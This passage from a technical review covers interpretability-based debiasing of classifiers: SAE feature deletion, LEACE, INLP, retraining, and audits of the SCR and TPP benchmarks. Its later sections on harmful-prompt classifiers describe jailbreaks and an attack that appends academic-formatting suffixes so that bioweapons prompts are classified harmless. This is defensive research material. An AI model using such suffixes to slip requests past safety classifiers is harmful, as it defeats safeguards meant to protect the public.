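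Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, since a vector could in principle encode the attribute like an encrypted message. On the biographies, erasers that aim for more than linear protection show a clear trade-off between hiding gender and preserving profession. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces the representation to a smaller space in which men and women have similar distributions. With 200 dimensions left, gender accuracy was 84–86% and profession accuracy about 77%. With 50 left, gender accuracy fell to 68–70% and profession accuracy to 68–73%.

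The trade-off has since improved. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) evaluates erasure with classifiers trained after the edit, a test that Elazar and Goldberg's result supports. On one set of representations, its method reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, close to chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, two versions of an earlier nonlinear eraser, Obliviator, had profession accuracies of 56% and 61%. With a LLaMA model, the new method kept profession accuracy at 81%, but gender accuracy was about 63%.

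### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A developer who has both profession and gender labels for some male nurses and female professors has the simpler option of training a new classifier on balanced data without changing the representation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) argue for this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. When the classifier is a linear probe on a frozen representation, the probe is the last layer, so retraining it means fitting one more logistic regression.

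One can draw the same number of examples from each of the four groups, or keep all the examples and weight them. If group $(y, g)$ has $n_{yg}$ examples, the weighted loss is

$$\sum_{j} \frac{1}{4\,n_{y_j g_j}}\ \ell(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j + c,\ y_j).$$

Each group then contributes a quarter of the total, however rare it is. In the constructed example, balanced training with a squared-error loss gives the weights $(1, -0.75)$, so gender contributes nothing to the score. The feature penalty produces the same weights, but only if the SAE has found the gender direction exactly.

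The oracle in Marks and colleagues' experiments is a classifier of this kind, and its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than SHIFT's after retraining on both language models. A developer who has the labels can train such a classifier with very little effort, so SAE editing is worth the extra work only if it offers some other advantage.

Retraining the last layer requires enough examples from the rare groups to fit hundreds or thousands of weights. Using too few can hurt the classifier, as in Ahsan and colleagues' skin-image experiment, where retraining a ResNet-50's last layer with 100 labelled images lowered its worst-group accuracy. Retraining also leaves gender information in the vectors, so it does not help a developer who plans to share the vectors and has promised to remove that information.

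### What each method requires

All the methods in the table need task labels to train the final classifier. The label column lists what they need in addition.

| Method | Additional labels | Parts to train | Guarantee | Cost | Readability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature deletion (SHIFT) | None; a person judges features | SAEs; optionally a new probe | None | High unless SAEs already exist; dozens of features to read | A person can inspect each deleted feature | The signal survives in the SAE error or in unflagged features |
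| Feature penalty | None; a written rubric | SAE and probe | The probe ignores listed directions if the penalty is strong enough | High unless an SAE exists; a language model rates every feature | A person can inspect each penalised feature | Tilted directions or an overly broad list |
| INLP | Attribute, on data where it differs from the task label | A series of probes | None fixed in advance | Low | Directions without descriptions | Removes useful dimensions |
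| LEACE | As for INLP | None; calculates averages and covariances | No linear classifier beats a constant guess on the fitting data | Very low | One direction for a binary attribute | Nonlinear probes recover the attribute; useful signal goes with it |
| Adversarial debiasing | As for INLP, usually on examples with task labels | Encoder, classifier and adversary | None | Moderate with a frozen model, high otherwise | None | A new probe recovers the attribute |
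| Last-layer retraining | Attribute, for examples from all four groups | New probe | None | Very low | None beyond the probe's weights | Too few examples from rare groups |

Of the methods in the table, only the SAE ones could reveal an unwanted signal that nobody has already identified. The supervised methods take less compute, and LEACE comes with a proof, but the developer must know in advance what to remove.

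### Direct comparisons on text classifiers

The main SAE experiments on text do not show which approach works better when both are possible, because the main comparisons for SHIFT and the feature penalty do not include INLP, LEACE or adversarial training.

Yin and colleagues include a method they call linear probing, which trains a classifier on a small number of SAE features. Despite its name, it is unrelated to probe-based erasure, since it does not remove gender from anything. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.0% on Pythia-70M and 87.5% on Gemma-2-2B.

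*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) combines the two approaches on text. Its method clusters document embeddings, selects the SAE features that share the most information with the clusters, and builds a LEACE-type eraser from those features, all without attribute labels. The experimental design is a useful model for other comparisons. One test keeps the selected features fixed and varies only how the eraser removes them. Another replaces the features with principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and matches how far the two erasers move the training vectors. These controls separate the benefit of choosing good directions from the effect of removing more.

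The published scores for SHIFT and LEACE come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the two methods. LEACE's 77.3% profession accuracy was measured with BERT on 28 occupations with their natural gender imbalance. SHIFT's 93.1% was measured with Pythia-70M on two occupations, with gender and occupation perfectly correlated in the training data. Random guessing is right half the time with two balanced occupations and far less often with 28.

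A fair test would take little extra work. One could fit LEACE on gender labels from balanced biographies, which Marks and colleagues already used for their feature skyline, then edit the ambiguous biographies, retrain the Pythia probe on their profession labels, and measure its accuracy for all four groups on separate balanced data. Fitting LEACE on the ambiguous set itself would be unfair, because the result follows from LEACE's proof.

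SHIFT edits the model at many layers, so the comparison should apply LEACE at many layers too. Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing to do this. It fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the next layer, fits a new eraser to the vectors there, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers produce.

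Editing every layer can harm the model. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed parts of speech from Pythia-160M, its prediction loss rose from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte. Removing random directions raised it only to 0.99. Gender is much less central to grammar than parts of speech, so removing it would probably do less damage, but anyone comparing this method with SHIFT would need to check that.

If LEACE matched SHIFT in such a test, a developer with gender labels would have little reason to train SAEs for this task.

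## Checking that the unwanted signal is gone

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of features for each classifier, so testing it on many SAEs and tasks is slow. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues automated SHIFT in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), turning it into a benchmark called spurious correlation removal (SCR). They designed SCR to compare SAEs, but its score also puts debiasing results on a common scale.

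### How SCR works

1. Take texts with two binary labels, such as profession and gender, and train a linear probe on a biased set in which the two labels coincide.
2. Train a second probe to predict the unintended label, and rank the SAE's features by how much they contribute to it.
3. Set the top $N$ features to zero and leave the rest of the vector, including the SAE error, as it was.
4. Without retraining the biased probe, measure how accurately it predicts the intended label on a balanced set.

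For the ranking, let $\mathbf{u}$ be the weights of the second probe. Feature $i$ gets the score

$$(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}),$$

where $\bar{f}_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar{f}_i^{\,-}$ are its average activations on texts with and without the attribute. A feature that is equally active on biographies of men and women scores zero, however strongly its direction aligns with the probe.

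The benchmark score is the accuracy gained, divided by the gap between the biased probe and an oracle probe trained on unbiased data:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the ablation did not improve accuracy, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. For SHIFT on Pythia-70M, the published accuracies give $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$. The same calculation works for SHIFT's other results:

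| SHIFT result | Score | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, deletion only | 0.86 | 54.0% |
| Pythia-70M, with retraining | 1.00 | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, deletion only | 0.30 | 51.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with retraining | 1.00 | 52.4% |

In the third row, deletion removed about 97% of the Gemma classifier's excess agreement with gender, measured against the oracle, yet the score is only 0.30. The score depends on average accuracy, so leftover gender information and a badly placed threshold both lower it. Because SCR never retrains the probe, a low score doesn't show which of the two caused it.

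### Results on biographies and product reviews

Karvonen and colleagues tested two pairs of occupations from the biographies dataset on each language model. The table shows their best result with any SAE.

| Language model and occupations | Signal removed | Accuracy on the other signal, before → after | Agreement with the removed signal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | Gender | 72 → 91 | 77 → 52 |
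| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | Gender | 63 → 88 | 86 → 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | Profession | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | Profession | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

All figures are percentages on balanced data. Because the researchers picked the best SAE by its test result, a developer should expect somewhat less.

On Gemma, the researchers deleted profession features to improve the prediction of gender, because the biased probes relied mostly on profession. This is a fair test of whether an SAE separates the two signals, but it doesn't show that deleting features can remove gender from a profession classifier built on Gemma. The probe's training settings also mattered a great deal. With large batches, the predictions of a Gemma probe trained on the biased data matched gender less than 55% of the time. The researchers switched to smaller batches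 to get a probe that used both signals, since otherwise there would have been little to remove. A developer might therefore reduce a probe's reliance on gender just by changing the batch size, before trying an SAE.

On Pythia, deleting features from a single SAE was enough. The professor–nurse classifier was 59% accurate before editing. Deleting features from ordinary SAEs at the initial token vectors and in layers 0–4 raised its accuracy to 88%, and deleting them from one Top-K SAE at layer 4 instead raised it to 90%. As on Gemma, the deletion worked without an SAE for the initial token vectors.

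The first version of SCR ranked features by their effect on the biased probe, as SHIFT does, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rate how closely each one related to gender or profession. The researchers adjusted the prompts by comparing Claude's ratings with 60 of their own. After that, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Scores with and without Claude's ratings correlated at 0.81, so the cheaper version relies on labels alone. That version tests whether an SAE has removable gender features, but not whether a person could find them without gender labels, which was SHIFT's main attraction.

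The second dataset contains Amazon reviews, labelled by product category and by whether the review is positive. The category pairs include books against CDs and vinyl, and pet supplies against office products. Karvonen and colleagues left out Pythia-70M here because its probes were poor at recognising product categories. They report that, on Gemma, SAEs could still remove the unwanted signal and newer types of SAE still did better than the original one. They present these results as a chart of scores and do not compare them with word deletion, so the question that SHIFT's lead author wanted to settle with a task of this kind remains open.

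### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that researchers can make coincide. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works with any set of classes. One trains a probe for each class, deletes the features that contribute most to class $i$, and checks every probe again. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, the score is

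$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

Suppose that deleting the nurse features lowers the accuracy of the nurse probe by 30 percentage points and that of the professor, surgeon and teacher probes by an average of 2 points. The nurse features then contribute $0.30 - 0.02 = 0.28$ to the score.

TPP measures collateral damage, so a deletion that hurt all the probes equally would score zero even if it erased the target completely. But no classifier in this test relies on an unwanted signal, so a high TPP score is at best indirect evidence that deletion would stop a classifier from relying on such a signal.

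*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined SCR and TPP with six other tests and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. In the main comparison, which ablates 20 features on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on both SCR and TPP. For most other types, SCR scores fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that a larger SAE splits a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so ablating a fixed number leaves more of the concept in place. However, the decline persisted when they ablated more features. Matryoshka SAEs showed no SCR advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M, which the researchers attribute to that model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions.

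### Why scores of 0.86 and 0.17 can both be right

Chanin (2026) audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* In one part of the audit, Chanin repeated them five times, with different random seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Its mean SCR score was 0.174 with 10 ablated features and 0.351 with 500, far below SHIFT's 0.86 on Pythia.

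Much of this difference disappears once the language model is the same, because SHIFT's deletion scores only 0.30 on Gemma. Even then, the experiments differ in several other ways:

- SHIFT deletes features throughout the network, while the benchmark edits one layer.
- A person chose SHIFT's features and stopped when no irrelevant ones were left on the list. The benchmark deletes a fixed number, which may be too few or too many. In Chanin's runs, the score peaked at 0.364 with 100 features and then fell slightly.
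- SHIFT's score comes from professors and nurses only. The benchmark averages over two datasets and several pairs of classes.
- Marks and colleagues chose the Gemma layer that left the most room for improvement, while the benchmark tests an SAE at whatever layer it reads.
- The biased probes have different training settings, so they rely on the unintended signal to different degrees.

So the low scores are consistent with SHIFT's published result, but they suggest that 0.86 is a poor forecast of what a developer would get with one SAE, a different task and a simple rule for choosing features.

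### What the audit found

A good test of SAEs should give higher scores to better ones. Chanin first checked whether SCR does this by following four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features ablated, SCR fell as training went on. With 10 ablated, it fell for two of the four SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had found in 2024 that SCR rises during training, but the two results are compatible. Karvonen's SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens and reached 85% of their final score within the first 20 million, whereas Chanin measured the trend after the first 100 million. SCR apparently rises quickly at the start and can then decline while the SAE keeps improving in other ways.

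The second check used artificial vectors made from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could measure how well each SAE had recovered those directions. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and built a perfect one by hand, using the 4,096 most frequent true directions and their true activations as its features. With 10 features ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one.

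| Features ablated | Rank correlation of SCR with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 50 | -0.31 |
| 100 | -0.15 |
| 500 | -0.64 |

True quality here is the average cosine similarity between each of the SAE's directions and the true direction it is matched with. At 500 features, better SAEs tend to get lower scores. Even the encouraging figure for 10 features ranged from +0.90 to -0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the true features were active, although each of these variants had only five trained SAEs.

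The constructed example from the discussion of SHIFT suggests one reason why a perfect SAE can lose. The classifier keeps its old weights and predicts "nurse" when its output is above 0.5. In the results below, an exact tie counts as a coin flip.

| Gender deleted | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female professor | Male professor | Accuracy | SCR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 75% | 0 |
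| 70% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 87.5% | 0.5 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 0 |

An SAE that captures 70% of the gender signal gets a score of 0.5, and one that captures all of it gets 0, because deleting the whole signal moves every nurse down to the threshold. After retraining, however, complete deletion works better because the classifier ignores gender, whereas after partial deletion it still uses the remaining signal. The exact ties are specific to this example, but in general a more complete deletion shifts the scores further from the threshold that the probe learned.

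At 500 features, a simpler explanation is that a perfect SAE may need only one or two features for the unwanted attribute, so nearly all the other deletions remove features for something else. In a poorer SAE, the useful signal may be spread over more features, so more of it could survive. The damage may also be unusually large in the artificial test because 500 features are 12% of that SAE, compared with less than 1% of the Gemma Scope SAE.

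TPP did no better. At 10 features, its correlation with true quality was -0.03. The correlation was +0.42 when the test used directions too rare for the SAEs to have learned, although a sound test should show no relationship there.

Chanin concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. This weakens claims that one type of SAE is better because of its SCR score, including the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in *SAEBench*. However, that comparison used 20 features, and at that number the correlation on the main artificial dataset was still positive. The audit also does not show that ablation fails to debias a given classifier. If a professor–nurse classifier's accuracy on balanced data rises from 72% to 91%, that is a direct measurement of the classifier, and it remains valid even if the best SAE for debiasing is not the one that best describes the language model.

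SCR is much lower for an SAE with no useful content. Chanin replaced the weights of a Gemma Scope SAE with random ones, adjusted so that about as many features were active at a time as in the original. With 10 features, the random SAE scored -0.002, compared with 0.208 for the original in the same set-up. He also kept the original SAE's activations but shuffled the directions among its features. This left its interpretability score unchanged at 0.790 but again reduced SCR to -0.002. Interpretability tests depend only on when a feature is active, whereas a deletion subtracts the feature's direction. A developer who finds that a feature's top texts are all about women has therefore checked when the feature is active, but not the direction that the deletion subtracts.

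### Random-feature baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE has to be learned for it to do well on common tests. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same text. In the first, the directions were random and never changed. In the second, the detectors were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions. In the third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

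The headline comparisons are close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test tries to change one fact in the language model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. These baseline figures do not all come from the same version, however, as the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

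| Version | Variance explained | Concept from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random detectors | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing is clearly worse with truly fixed directions. Across all their models and layers, Korznikov and colleagues found that the trained SAE did significantly better, in the statistical sense, in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so "match" is somewhat too strong.

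The strongest baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point while having a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can bring a direction much closer to a real feature than chance would. Even so, the gaps are small enough that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

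None of the four tests in this study debiases a classifier. The obvious control would be to repeat a debiasing experiment with an equally sparse fixed-direction SAE trained on the same text, choosing and deleting the same number of features in the same way. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will align slightly with gender by chance, and a ranking based on gender labels will find them. If deleting these worked equally well, the improvement would come from the labels, not from what the SAE had learned. In SHIFT, where a person chooses the features, the control would also test whether people can pick out useful ones when the directions have no meaning.

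### Checks in order

All but the last two of these checks on a single classifier need test data in which the intended and unintended signals sometimes disagree, and the last two are much more informative with such data. SHIFT can edit a classifier without disambiguating labels, but verifying the edit requires them. Testing needs far fewer of these labels than training does. With 100 examples in each of the four groups, a group accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

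1. Measure accuracy on a balanced set, overall and for each group, along with the agreement between the predictions and the unintended label. If the two weakest groups are male nurses and female professors, the classifier still uses gender. If the weakest groups share a profession, as they probably did after SHIFT's deletion on Gemma, the threshold has moved, and refitting the classifier's constant may be enough. The worst of several groups also tends to look worse than it is. If all four had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest of four measurements with 100 examples each would average about 76%.

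2. Train new probes to predict the unintended label from the edited vectors, using data in which it is independent of the intended label. Try both a linear probe and a small neural network, and run them on the unedited vectors for comparison. If the linear probe is at 50% and the network at 80%, the edit has hidden the signal only from linear classifiers, which is all that LEACE guarantees. If either probe succeeds, the developer can't promise that the information is gone. The classifier may still ignore it, but retraining could change that, so the first check has to follow any retraining.

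3. Delete or penalise an equal number of random features. They should affect the classifier about as strongly as the chosen ones. If the random set brings the same improvement, the meaning of the chosen features does not explain it. A fixed-direction SAE tests something else, namely whether the learned directions were necessary.

4. Delete the obvious words from the text and train an ordinary probe on what remains, choosing its layer without looking at the balanced results. If this works as well as the SAE, as it did on the biographies, the experiment gives no reason to use an SAE for that task. If word deletion fails and feature deletion succeeds, the SAE has probably captured something that depends on context.

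5. Repeat the experiment with several random seeds, for the probe and the data split and, if possible, for the SAE's own training. By Chanin's estimate, two single SCR scores with 500 ablated features have to differ by about 0.09 before the difference means much. When he trained four similar SAEs from three different seeds, each seed produced a different winner on SCR with 10 features. An improvement that is smaller than the spread between runs, or that disappears with a newly trained SAE, is not one to rely on.

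6. Measure what the edit cost on the intended task. Train one probe on balanced data with the original vectors and another with the edited ones, then compare their accuracy. Because both probes are newly trained, a misplaced threshold can't account for the difference, and any substantial loss means that the edit removed useful information. An edit can pass a fairness test and fail this one. When Bărbălau and colleagues zeroed gender features, for example, image retrieval became fairer, but hair-colour prediction in the worst group fell almost to guessing.

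## Evidence on generalisation across tasks and data shifts

A good result on one dataset can generalise in three ways, and each needs its own test. The whole procedure may work when repeated on other tasks. The features selected for one task may also be the right ones to delete for another. An edited classifier may stay accurate on data that differ from its training data.

Most published experiments test the method on a new task. The automated version of SHIFT covers several pairs of occupations and product categories, the feature penalty covers three text tasks, and other studies cover images. However, success with one procedure is only weak evidence for the others, because they work differently. SHIFT deletes features throughout the network, the penalty constrains the classifier's weights, and the image methods mute features, rescale them or project out directions.

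Tests on new data differ in how far the data shift from the training set. In the biographies and Waterbirds tests, the test set breaks the correlation that the researchers built into the training set, but the texts or images are otherwise much the same. Wu and colleagues tested their toxicity and preference classifiers on texts from other sources. Larger shifts, such as a new language or a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training), appear mainly in studies that use SAE features as the classifier's inputs. The main studies are *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), and a set of negative results from Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025).

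| Task and study | Model | Unintended signal | Known beforehand? | Shift in the test data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse, SHIFT | Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B | Gender | Yes | Correlation removed | Close to the oracle after retraining; word deletion did as well on Pythia |
| Pairs of occupations, automated SHIFT | Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B | Gender or profession | Yes | Correlation removed | Accuracy up 19–25 points with the best SAE |
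| Amazon reviews, automated SHIFT | Gemma-2-2B | Product category or sentiment | Yes | Correlation removed | Some of the signal removed; no comparison with word deletion |
| Toxicity, feature penalty | Mistral-7B | Anything off-topic | No | Queries from another source | F1 5.6 points above the best rival |
| Reply preference, feature penalty | Mistral-7B | Anything off-topic | No | Another benchmark | 1.0 point above the best rival |
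| Diagnosis, feature penalty | Mistral-7B | Anything off-topic | No | None | 3.0 points above the best rival, within the noise |
| Waterbirds, several methods | AlexNet, ResNet-50, CLIP | Background | Usually | Correlation removed | Mostly better than no editing; simpler methods sometimes win |
| Skin tumours, muting | AlexNet, ResNet-50 | Coloured bandages | Yes | Correlation removed | Worst group up 13–41 points with 50 labels |
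| Bioweapons prompts, Bricken and colleagues | 18-layer model, Claude 3 Sonnet | Requests for academic formatting | No, found with SAE features | Translated, encoded and human-written prompts | Features ahead on translations, slightly behind on human-written prompts |
| Eight text tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | None named | – | Translation, altered names, harder examples | Features as inputs trailed logistic regression |
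| Harmful intent, Smith and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, chat version | Formatting of the source datasets | No, found with SAE features | New datasets and jailbreaks | Features as inputs trailed linear probes |

Most of the large gains come from experiments in which the researchers knew the signal beforehand and had data that would expose it. When they did not name a signal beforehand, only the toxicity task shows a clear gain from editing, and the cause of that gain is uncertain because there was no random-feature control.

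### Features as inputs and features as edits

A classifier that uses SAE features as inputs reads the activations of a chosen set $I$ and nothing else:

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i \in I} a_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c.$$

An edited classifier also reads the SAE error and every feature that nobody deleted.

A classifier restricted to the intended SAE features needs the SAE to capture the intended signal, whereas a classifier edited to remove the unintended features needs it to capture the unintended signal. Suppose the SAE captures only 20% of the intended signal but all of the unintended signal. The restricted classifier then has little signal to use, while the edited classifier loses the unintended signal and keeps all of the intended signal, most of it in the SAE error. If the SAE instead captures all of the intended signal but only 20% of the unintended signal, the restricted classifier does well,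 but the edited classifier still receives 80% of the unintended signal.

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, SHIFT's lead author, Marks, objected to judging SAEs in general by how well their features work as classifier inputs. He would expect sparse probes, which read only a few features, to do little or no better than ordinary probes on new data, even with a perfect SAE. He thinks such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He considers a test of interpretability fair when people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use, as in SHIFT.

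A member of the DeepMind team replied that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to linear probes. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

In the ambiguous biographies, features for "she" predict the label as well as features for nursing do, so a sparse probe could use both. This supports one of Marks's points, that sparsity limits how many signals a classifier uses but does not favour the intended ones.

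The input experiments still help us judge edits, because they show whether features keep their meaning on new data and how much information the SAE error contains. Both affect what deleting a feature can achieve.

### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about biology. They recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, a step called max-pooling. Classifiers using these features did about as well as those using the model's own vectors, or slightly better, on synthetic test prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. They asked readers to treat their results as preliminary.

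The most encouraging result came from a test set with a large shift. It contained prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The classifier using SAE features had an AUC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for the one using the model's own vectors.

The researchers also found a signal that they had not planted. One feature with a strong weight towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. It appeared in 10–15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and most of those examples were harmless.

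They confirmed the problem with an attack that added each of three suffixes about formatting to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier built on SAE features and the one built on the model's own vectors both now labelled nearly all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless. Suffixes that mostly thanked the chatbot, based on the coordinates with the largest weights in the second classifier, had far less effect. The SAE had therefore exposed a weakness that both classifiers shared.

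Bricken and colleagues then zeroed the formatting feature and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on several synthetic datasets, as expected where the correlation also holds in the test data, but did not change on human-written prompts. They do not report repeating the attack on the retrained classifier, which would have shown whether it had stopped using the formatting or had picked it up from other features.

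They also trained a classifier on the SAE error alone, and it did about as well as one trained on the features or on the complete vectors. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes activations too small, so a remnant of every feature stays in the error. If so, zeroing a feature in an SAE of this kind leaves a weaker copy of its signal in the error, and retraining could strengthen the classifier's use of that copy. They did not investigate this further, and other types of SAE may leave smaller remnants.

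### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether SAE features help when training data are poor. They collected 113 two-class text datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They took Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 vector at the last token of each text. They then selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The alternative classifiers used the original vectors and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

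The comparison imitates how a developer would choose a method. For each dataset, the developer picks the method with the best score on held-out training data and records its test score, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes would have slightly lowered the average test score.

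The researchers then made the data harder in three ways, by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. When data was scarce or imbalanced, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. For flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because held-out data with corrupted labels can't be used to choose between probes, and found no advantage for the SAE probe. SAE probes did win on some individual datasets, but a developer could not reliably tell in advance which ones.

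These results cast doubt on earlier successes. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooled SAE features beat probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE features at the last token. But the alternatives can combine tokens too. An attention-pooled probe learns one vector $\mathbf{q}$ that decides which tokens matter and another, $\mathbf{v}$, that scores them:

$$s = \sum_t \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\mathbf{x}_{t'}\cdot\mathbf{q}}}\;(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}).$$

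When this probe was added to the alternatives, the SAE features' share of wins fell to 8.7%. For their comparison, Bricken and colleagues max-pooled each coordinate of the model's vector, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers on SAE features outperformed other methods, but they also combined features across tokens and compared them only with single-token probes. Part of the advantage in both studies may therefore come from how the researchers combined the tokens.

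The dataset collection seems to be a sound test. Chanin found the SCR benchmark unreliable, but found that a benchmark derived from these 113 datasets was the most reliable of those he audited. For one SAE and five-feature probes, an accuracy difference of 0.008 between two single runs was enough to be meaningful.

### When a feature stops working

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on eight tasks in which the test texts differ from the training texts. Three change the language, three alter names or replace historical figures with cartoon characters, and two use deliberately extreme versions of the task. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the original vectors.

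To examine whether the probes had relied on irrelevant features, the researchers had a language model describe the top eight features for each of three tasks, and had another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance. They then removed features, starting with the least relevant. This is the closest their study comes to editing a classifier, since it selects the classifier's inputs based on what the features mean.

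| Task | Change in AUC from eight features to one |
|---|---|
| Recognising the phrase "living room" | +0.024 |
| Judging whether a text answers a question | +0.052 |
| Recognising politicians | 0.077, direction unclear |

For the politicians, the researchers report an increase of 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight features, so they probably meant a decrease. Even the two clear gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

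In the "living room" task, one feature detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on the test texts, which were in French. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was right for English texts but too broad.

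A feature of this kind would make an edit fail without warning. For example, if a developer deletes a feature described as "female pronouns" from an English biographies classifier, but the feature is active only on English pronouns, the deletion would have no effect on French biographies. Any gender signal that the probe's weights still use could then affect its predictions. A penalty could work better if the French and English signals share a direction, because it constrains the weights whether or not the feature is active. None of these studies tests either case. A developer who plans to use a classifier in another language would need to repeat the word-swap test in that language.

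Wrong feature descriptions cause a related problem. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who filtered features by their descriptions would have removed nearly all of the intended signal.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports more mixed results for answerability (whether a text contains the answer to a question). It compares individual SAE features with linear probes. The features were selected and the probes trained on one question-answering dataset, then both were tested on others. Performance varied greatly between test sets. A few features matched the linear probe on unfamiliar data, and in some cases there were features that worked well where the probe failed. So the SAE may contain a suitable feature, but it is hard to find without examples of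 the new data.

### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose a safety-relevant task in which the classifier must detect harmful requests, even when a jailbreak disguises them, without flagging harmless requests that contain alarming words. They used vectors from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. To test the classifier on unfamiliar data, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocent transformations, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

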